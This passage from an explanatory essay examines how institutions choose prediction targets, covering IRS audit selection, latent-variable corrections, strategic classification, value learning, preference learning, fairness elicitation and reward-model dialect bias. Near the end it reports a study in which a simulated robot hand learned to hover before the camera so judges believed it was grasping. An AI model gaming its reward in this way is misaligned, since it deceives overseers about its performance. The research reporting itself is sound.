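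The better target is also more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in examiners' time, while other EITC audits cost about $23. Switching from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra money found would far exceed the extra cost. This is true if the IRS can hire the examiners. On a fixed budget, though, each new audit would replace nearly ten of the old ones, which together would find more unless the yield fell steeply further down the ranking. The researchers accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first, and suggest that it could eventually check business deductions by post.

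Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always relative to the outcome somebody chose to predict. The argument responds to institutions' frequent objection that a fairer model will be less accurate. The tax figures support Cofone's argument when an institution is choosing between targets, since a model can be very accurate about credits and still miss most of the unpaid tax. But once the target is settled and correct, forcing a model to equalise some rate between groups can make it less accurate.

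A new target would not remove every cause of the gap. Ranking returns by the credits people had actually overclaimed produced a gap of 1.08 points, compared with 1.96 in the IRS's selection, so prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. The IRS also uses birth records to check whether claimants are related to the children they claim. The father's details were missing for 54 percent of Black claimants with children and 37 percent of others, so the IRS is less able to use these records to confirm a Black father's truthful claim.

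The IRS acknowledged the disparities in May 2023, according to TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector for tax administration. The IRS (2023) told the Senate in a letter that September that it had changed how its automated scores use information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways to select EITC cases. By May 2025, the IRS had cut the number of EITC audits and moved staff to other work, but had no results yet, according to the inspector's report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. A later letter published by the Senate Finance Committee put the audit rate at 0.7 percent for low-income EITC claimants and 0.6 percent for people earning $500,000 to $1 million.

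All of these targets measure money, not dishonesty, which is good enough for collecting tax that people owe even after an honest mistake.

### What random checks cost

Without random checks, the IRS could have compared these targets only among people whom its old target had selected.

The checks do not have to fall on everyone equally. An agency can check some kinds of case more often, provided every case has a known chance of selection above zero and each result is weighted by one divided by that chance. Suppose an agency with 10,000 claims checks half of the 200 with the highest scores and one in 100 of the other 9,800. It finds 40 errors in the first 100 checks and 5 in the other 98. The estimated number of errors is

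40 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 580,

or 5.8 percent of claims, although 23 percent of the checks found an error. A model trained on the unweighted results would learn that errors are about four times as common as they are. The weighted estimate has its own weakness, because five people account for 500 of the 580 errors. If chance had produced three such people instead of five, the estimate would have been 380.

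Much of the burden of collecting these labels falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Elzayn and colleagues use estimates that an ordinary audit by post takes a taxpayer 30 hours and costs them $643, including the value of their time. The IRS's random audits probably take longer, because they go through a return almost line by line. Even at 30 hours each, the 72,000 random audits would have taken taxpayers more than two million hours. Audits can also freeze a refund that a poor household is counting on, and discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

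Still, random audits were only about 2 percent of all IRS audits for 2014. If using their results to improve targeting prevents even a small share of the pointless audits among the other 98 percent, taxpayers as a whole are better off. Random audits also distribute the burden by chance, whereas targeted audits fell on Black claimants about three times as often as on others. An institution can reduce the harm of a random check by continuing to pay people during it.

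The IRS has since cut back its random sample and started using AI to choose it. According to FedScoop, it drew between 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014, but only about 1,500 in 2020 and 4,000 in 2021. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) criticises the agency for not documenting key parts of the AI method. If the missing details prevent anyone from reconstructing each return's chance of selection, the weights above are impossible to calculate and the labels become selective again.

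### Modelling the error

Sometimes no single record is good enough, but an institution has several imperfect ones. A latent-variable model treats the target construct as an unobserved quantity Z that influences every record. In the simplest version, with everything on a standard scale,

Y₁ = λ₁Z + error, Y₂ = λ₂Z + error, Y₃ = λ₃Z + error,

where each λ measures how closely a record follows Z. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two records is the product of their λs, which allows an analyst to work out how good each one is without ever observing Z:

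λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

For example, a welfare agency's old cases might contain three signs of intent to defraud: an independent reviewer's rating, a caseworker's suspicion and an earlier sanction. If the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.48, r₁₃ = 0.40 and r₂₃ = 0.30, the formula gives λ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the reviewer's rating is the best guide to intent of the three.

Now suppose that caseworkers tend to sanction the people they already suspect, rightly or wrongly. The errors in those two records become correlated, and r₂₃ rises to, say, 0.45. The estimated λs become 0.65 for the reviewer, 0.73 for the caseworker and 0.61 for the sanction. The caseworker's record now appears more accurate than the independent reviewer's, because the two worse records agree with each other. The analyst can't detect this problem from the model's fit, which is perfect because three λs can almost always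 reproduce three correlations. More records would allow some checks, but an error shared by all of them would become part of Z.

In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) applied such a model to the hospital data. They treated health as the latent variable behind eight measures, including costs, blood pressure and the number of chronic conditions. When the score was built to predict cost, White patients had 0.96 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients with the same score. Adjusting the cost model for race reduced this difference to 0.58, and predicting latent health instead reduced it to 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also estimated that care for White patients cost about 22 percent more than care for equally healthy Black patients.

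This result is promising, but the test was easy. The number of chronic conditions was one of the eight measures that defined latent health, so a score for latent health should track it well. A measure of health that the model had never used would have been a harder test.

When only one proxy is available, the missing information has to come from outside the data. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard give diabetes as an example in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. An estimated 29 percent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of insured Americans with diabetes. If 10 percent of both groups had the disease, records would show 7.1 percent of the uninsured and 8.4 percent of the insured as diabetic. A model trained on diagnoses would wrongly rate the uninsured as healthier. Dividing each recorded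 rate by the share of cases that are diagnosed, 0.71 for the uninsured and 0.84 for the insured, recovers the true rate of 10 percent.

Their model makes this correction person by person. It assumes that everyone has an unobserved severity, which depends on features such as age. People have diabetes if their severity is above one threshold, but doctors diagnose it only above a second, higher threshold, which is highest for people without insurance. The survey data included blood sugar measurements, so the researchers could check the predictions against who actually had diabetes. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, while in both groups theirs came close to a model trained on actual disease.

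The correction works because medical surveys had already established what percentage of cases doctors miss, which diagnoses alone could not have shown. No equivalent of a blood test exists for whether someone has committed a crime. A recorded arrest rate of 3 percent could mean that 10 percent of people offended and police caught 30 percent of them, or that 6 percent offended and police caught half. More arrest data would make the 3 percent figure more precise but would not help anyone choose between the two explanations.

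Mikhaeil and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their method to the simulated population of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Their model predicted offending better than ordinary regressions did, but they had centred its starting assumptions on the correct values. When they supplied a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood policing and crime, its errors again varied with the neighbourhood. They concede that this link is virtually impossible to measure in real life.

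A Bayesian model can show how much the results depend on the guess about detection. An analyst who thinks police catch between 30 and 60 percent of offenders can enter that whole range and find that a 3 percent arrest rate implies that 5 to 10 percent of people offend. If a group looks riskier than another at one end of the range and safer at the other, the data don't support treating it as riskier. An ordinary risk score also depends on an assumption about detection, usually that it is the same everywhere, but nobody has to write that assumption down. Correcting for detection may raise legal problems if it requires using a person's race or another protected trait.

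### When people adapt to the score

Even a well-chosen target can deteriorate once people know about it. Researchers call the problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. In their model, an institution announces a rule f, and a person with features x then changes them to whatever x′ maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the benefit of the decision and c is the cost of making the change.

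Suppose an agency investigates everyone with a score of 60 or more. Claimants will spend up to ten hours rearranging paperwork to avoid an investigation, and each hour takes one point off their score. Everyone between 60 and 70 will do the work and escape. The agency can respond by lowering its threshold to 50. People who started above 60 would then need more than ten hours, so they give up and the agency investigates them as it first intended. But people who started between 50 and 60, whom it never meant to investigate, must now spend up to ten hours each to avoid it. If claimants who struggle with the language need two hours per point, they can take off only five points in ten hours. Those who started between 55 and 60 will be investigated, while other people with the same original scores escape.

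Whether adaptation is harmful depends on whether it changes the target construct or only the feature. A claimant who starts keeping payslips and reports income correctly has improved, and the score should fall, but one who moves wages into a relative's bank account has only gamed the score. In France, correcting an income figure downward raises a household's risk of selection, so a household that learned this might leave a wrong figure alone and accept a smaller benefit, a response that discussions of fraud tend to overlook. To reward only improvement, a designer has to know which features cause the outcome and which merely accompany it, as Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020, and a model trained to predict does not provide that knowledge.

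Agencies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did so for years, and IRS policy prevented Elzayn and colleagues from publishing which features drive audits. The argument has some merit for details that people can easily manipulate, such as the exact deduction that triggers an audit. It is much weaker for features that are hard to fake, such as child custody and birth records, and the US government has already disclosed that the IRS uses those.

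Secrecy about the target is harder still to defend. If the Swedish agency had announced that its model predicted mistakes, the obvious way for parents to lower their risk would have been to make fewer of them. Secrecy also may not stop the most capable cheats. Over 95 percent of American taxpayers use a professional preparer or guided software, and a dishonest preparer with thousands of clients could learn which returns attract audits. Random checks offer better protection because inside knowledge doesn't help anyone avoid them. Outsiders can also examine a confidential system under supervision. For the study by Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS gave members of the team its selection data, and the Treasury reviewed the results before publication.

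### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that some systems should not exist, even with a carefully chosen target. They criticise using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they selected eight consequential systems as case studies and concluded that the same objections applied to all eight.

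Several of their objections are familiar: institutions can't measure what they care about, the training data differ from the people a system goes on to score, technical fixes don't remove disparities between groups, and people adapt their behaviour to the system. But their case does not depend only on bad proxies. They also argue that life outcomes are hard to predict accurately with any amount of data, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing, even though a reminder or a bus fare would have solved the problem. Finally, they argue that a proper right to challenge decisions takes staff and time, which uses up the savings that justified the system. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

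The objection that people's futures are unpredictable applies more to COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than to welfare checks. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a parent will lose custody of a child, which hasn't happened yet and depends partly on the agency. A welfare check concerns whether last month's form is correct. That is already settled, and an investigator can often find out. The objections about the choice of target and people's ability to challenge decisions still apply to welfare scores.

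Institutions have alternatives to both algorithms and human discretion. People who defend algorithms usually reply that human decision-makers can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. But Liu and colleagues describe research on the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what an organisation would do without a model, and often it would apply simple priority rules. Housing offices, for instance, rank applicants by categories that mix health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help. Such rules can be unfair, but people can read and dispute them. An institution could also hold a lottery, or pay for more of whatever it is rationing.

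Trials and evaluations are a better guide than either side's general argument, and their results so far are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that a study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school found weak or no effects on pupils' success. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Because the trial combined predictions with advice, we can't tell from it how much the predictions contributed.

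Those education systems offer help to the people they flag, and benefits agencies could do the same. Hans de Zwart proposed that Amsterdam look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, which would use much of the same data as flagging claims for investigation. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the score wrongly flagged 970 people. If a search for unclaimed benefits made the same number of errors, 970 people would receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

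The target is also easier to define. Entitlement often depends on recorded facts such as age, income and household size, so an agency can sometimes apply the law's rules to its records without predicting anything. It would still miss people with no records, and some people would object to any search of their data. Recipients would also have good reason not to answer the letter unless the agency guaranteed that it wouldn't pass the results to its fraud investigators.

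## Learning the intended value from people's judgements

In the tax and hospital studies, researchers chose even the better targets in advance and may have left something out. Some AI researchers therefore propose value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices, comparisons and corrections, and treats no written objective as final. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a written objective to a contract. No contract covers every eventuality, so the parties rely on law and custom to fill the gaps, but a machine given an incomplete objective has neither to rely on.

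### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much harm can result from leaving things people value out of a machine's objective. In their model, people care about L qualities of the world, but the objective they give the machine includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any quality is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the machine can raise one quality only by lowering another.

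Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. A machine that optimises only revenue and engagement may at first raise the total to 20, with all four values at 5. But it will continue until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, for a total of 14.1.

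The loss stops at zero because going lower would not advance the machine's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be much worse. Optimising any fixed incomplete objective will eventually take people below any given level of welfare if pushing the world far enough in any direction always becomes impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted quality can fall far enough.

Only part of this applies to scoring people. A fraud model fits a formula to old cases and does not act on the world, so its error is present from the first case and doesn't grow. The theorem also assumes that the objective is right about the qualities it mentions, whereas a fraud label that includes honest mistakes is wrong about fraud itself. The theorem fits an agency better than the agency's model. If managers judge the agency by the money it recovers, and every year it lowers its threshold and shortens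 its deadlines, it is optimising an objective that omits claimants' time and trust.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is for the machine to leave every quality the objective doesn't mention as it was, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Another is for people to keep revising the objective so that it mentions whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, but it requires knowing what people currently value.

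### The written objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. It is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a formula:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written objective would produce in the situations the designer had in mind, and β is how good the system assumes designers are at writing objectives. The probabilities add up to one over all the objectives the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

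P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true objective) × P(true objective).

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's objective favoured dirt over grass and omitted lava because the training map had none. Lava covered about 5 percent of the test maps. On a map without lava, an objective that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the formula makes the two equally probable. The robot then planned for the worst case among the probable objectives, and it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written objective literally.

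A robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. The objectives in the test were simple weighted sums, and the researchers generated them instead of asking people to write them.

To see how the method might handle a fraud label, suppose an agency tells its system to flag incorrect forms. The agency may want to find every error or only deliberate fraud, and the system initially gives each aim a probability of 50 percent. The agency could instead have told the system to flag signs of concealment. If every incorrect form in the agency's pilot came from a fraudster who had concealed something, both instructions would flag the same people. The agency's choice of instruction would then give no evidence about its aim, and the probabilities would stay at 50 percent.

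Suppose now that the pilot includes many honest mistakes, that the instruction that suits the agency's aim is worth one unit more than the other, and that β is 2. An agency that wanted to find every error would choose "incorrect forms" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 percent, and one that wanted to find only fraud would choose it with probability 12 percent. The system would therefore assign a probability of 88 percent to the agency wanting to find every error.

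That conclusion would be unjustified if the agency had no records of concealment, because it would then have written "incorrect forms" whatever it wanted. The probability should then stay at 50 percent. Institutions often choose a target because they already have records of it, so the formula works only if it accounts for which labels were available. If it is still unclear what the agency wanted, the system could ask the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to the method.

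*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having the designer write a separate objective for each environment and then combining them. It assumes that, given the true objective, the designer writes each objective independently. A welfare department that took all its labels from one database would probably repeat the same error in every objective.

### Learning from comparisons

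People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to write a formula. Preference learning uses their comparisons to fit a reward model, r, which gives every outcome a score. The usual assumption is that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scoring function r gives options a and b equal scores, people are expected to prefer option a 50 percent of the time. If a scores 1 point more than b, they are expected to prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, 88 percent. Training adjusts r to make the comparisons people actually made as probable as possible. Another system can then use r as its objective. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

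The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If annotators compare pairs of comments, the model can learn which comments are worse, but not whether any of them breaks a rule, so somebody still has to set the threshold for a violation.

Pooling people's comparisons also hides who disagreed. If 80 percent of annotators choose a over b nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent choose a only one time in ten, annotators choose a 74 percent of the time overall. The model learns a gap of about 1.05 points between a and b, the same gap it would learn if every annotator chose a 74 percent of the time.

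### Asking which cases should be treated alike

People who can't define fairness may still recognise an unfair pair of decisions. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, propose showing people two cases and asking whether a fair system must treat them the same, must treat one at least as well as the other, or may treat them differently. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that respects the answers. If person A must do at least as well as person B, the requirement is

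P(favourable decision for B) − P(favourable decision for A) ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance.

The researchers tried this with 43 undergraduates, who each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said which pairs the model should treat equally. They asked for equal treatment 1,432 times, about 33 times each. Some students' requests reduced the model's accuracy very little, while others' reduced it about as much as mixing in random guesses would. Even among students who each asked for equal treatment of about 16 pairs, the model's error varied by nearly 8 percentage points when it enforced their requests equally strictly. Enforcing the requests more strictly tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants.

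Jung and colleagues caution that COMPAS did not affect these students, so the results are no basis for changing it. The method also doesn't change the prediction target, because the algorithm measured accuracy against rearrest. The students could limit how the model treated certain pairs, but they could not make it predict something else. Treating people equally can also mean treating them all badly. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said that the police at a campus protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but were hitting everyone else too.

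Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn a general measure of similarity from people's judgements of defendants. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) considers it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare defendants of different races fairly. It instead treats people as similar if their COMPAS scores give them the same rank within their own racial group. This avoids the human judge's prejudice but again relies on a score built to predict arrests.

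Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked how big a difference in risk scores people would accept between similar defendants. Thirty Black and thirty White respondents judged 200 pairs each. The gap that the median respondent would accept half of the time was 3.9 percentage points among Black respondents and 6.3 among White respondents. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two populations differ.

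The allowed differences between similar defendants add up. If similar defendants can be at most 3.9 points apart, then in a chain of ten defendants, each similar to the next, the first and last can be at most about 35 points apart, although nobody compared them directly.

Shah then checked several models against these limits. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

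| Model | Pairs over the limit | Accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with a 10-point limit | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the respondents' limits | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| The 10-point model, with its scores squeezed towards 50% | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the method. Squeezing moves a score of 65 percent to 51.5 and a score of 35 percent to 48.5, leaving the two people only 3 points apart. But a threshold of 50 percent still flags one and not the other. The squeezed model stays within every limit that Shah checked and makes the same decisions as before.

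Respondents also compared people only within one racial group. Shah points out that such rules would permit a model that scores everyone in one group 0 and everyone in the other 1.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Most toxicity models learn the majority's opinion, because their developers combine several annotators' labels into one. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. A designer specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four racial groups. The software selects annotators who match that description, predicts their ratings, repeats this with other juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. The designer can also vary the jury by topic, for instance adding women when the comment may be misogynistic.

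The figures below show how far the predictions were from the ratings annotators actually gave, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Average error, ordinary model | Average error, jury learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The ordinary model was worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, and jury learning removed most of that gap. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Giving the model only an annotator's groups cut the overall error from 0.90 to 0.81, and identifying the individual annotator cut it to 0.61. People in the same group evidently disagree a lot, so reserving a jury seat for a member of a group does not determine how that juror will vote.

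Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the training data implied, and using them changed 14 percent of the model's classifications. This shows how much the classifications depend on whose opinion counts, but it doesn't show that the new ones were better. The software predicted jurors' votes from labels they had given to other comments, without showing them the comments being classified, and whoever designed the jury decided which jurors to include.

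In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave the people concerned a larger role. They worked with a service that transports donated food and must decide which organisation receives each donation. Each participant built a model of their own views. The models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings. With three possible recipients, each model gives 2 points to the one it ranks first, 1 to the second and none to the third. If three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6, although most models rank A first.

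Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers report that taking part made the process fairer. But the service hands out goods, and losing a vote does not put anyone under suspicion. Claimants and fraud investigators would have much more to disagree about, including how many votes each side should get.

Participation on this scale is unusual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and found that most consulted people about specific details but did not let them make the main design decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which wanted the welfare model stopped, was also only advisory.

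### What behaviour cannot reveal

Any method that infers values from behaviour has to assume something about how the two are related. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't show which assumption is correct. Someone who always picks the best option by their own values behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who always picks the worst option by theirs. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

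A caseworker might send migrants' claims for investigation more often than other people's. They may care only about fraud but wrongly believe that migrants commit more of it, or they may know that migrants don't but mind less about inconveniencing them. Their decisions would be the same in both cases. A system that assumes people act sensibly on accurate beliefs would treat the extra harshness as something the caseworker values and copy it.

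The formula for preference learning makes a similar assumption, because it treats every consistent preference as a difference in quality. If annotators unconsciously favour Standard English by an amount δ, they choose according to

P(Standard version preferred) = σ(v(Standard) − v(other dialect) + δ),

where v is the quality they would see without the prejudice. For two equally good texts and a δ of 0.5, they prefer the Standard version 62 percent of the time. The reward model then learns that it is half a point better.

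Reward models show this kind of bias. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues compared how reward models handle African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. The models' agreement with human preferences was about 4 percent lower on average for texts in African American Language. The models often scored these texts lower than equivalent ones in mainstream English, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. The cause could be prejudiced comparisons in the training data or too few comparisons involving the dialect. Either way, training a language model on such rewards may give it the dialect bias that researchers have found when language models judge people.

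When annotators disagree, a developer needs to know whether they made mistakes or hold different views, because averaging removes mistakes but overrides the views of a minority. Chew and colleagues tried to separate the two using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and two months later they reviewed the labels without knowing who had given them. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. But when the researchers counted as errors only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators rather than between pairs.

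Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. Another of their tests supports this less clearly, because when annotators judged one another's labels, the difficulty of the item mattered almost as much as the strictness of the judge. Four annotators and a task about logic also provide little support for conclusions about hate speech. Even so, developers need to collect repeated judgements from the same people to tell a slip from a settled opinion.

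A reward model is also a proxy target, so a system that optimises it can exploit its errors. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera. The human judges' comparisons rewarded this behaviour because the hand appeared to be grasping the object. The result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also applies if people's comparisons omit something they care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes another line of research, on limiting how strongly a system optimises a faulty objective.

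### Can models learn a community's rules?

A newcomer to a workplace or an online forum learns many of its rules by watching what gets other people into trouble. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. Each model was placed in a simulated setting, such as a café, where it had to run errands among five to nine other characters. Everyone had to follow a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or using only certain doors, and a red X appeared over anyone who broke it. The researchers made the 50 rules arbitrary so that models could not rely on what they already knew.

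After 200 steps of practice, Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent, so most of the difficulty was in working out the rule. People reached 88 percent, but that figure counts only the best participant for each rule.

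The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It had seen 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this rule, but it dropped the rule only after a penalty of its own. Training a much smaller model on related tasks raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 percent without making it noticeably better at learning from others.

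This would be a serious drawback in a system that judges people, because its mistakes would harm them. A moderation model trained this way would have to remove acceptable comments before learning that they were acceptable. Real rules are usually easier to guess than NormGym's, but the evidence is worse, since moderators miss violations and punish people inconsistently.

### Use in real systems

No government is known to use any of these methods to score people for fraud, crime or child neglect. The welfare, court and child protection systems in Sweden, Rotterdam, Florida and Pennsylvania all predict recorded outcomes. The fairness studies with COMPAS used old records and did not affect any defendants.

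Preference learning affects judgements of conduct indirectly. Developers train general-purpose language models with it, and some platforms and employers use these models to assess comments or job applicants. But the annotators were mostly comparing replies to a user's request, not deciding whether anybody had broken a rule or deserved a job.

These methods suit targets that are largely matters of judgement, such as whether a comment is abusive. For those targets, it makes sense to collect people's judgements and decide openly whose count. Balagopalan and colleagues support this with their finding that models trained on judgements match people better than models trained on factual labels. The methods are much less suited to determining whether a parent meant to cheat when claiming benefits, because that is a fact about the parent. A reward model could learn to predict which benefit forms a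 hundred strangers would agree look most suspicious, but the agency would still have to ask the parent what happened.
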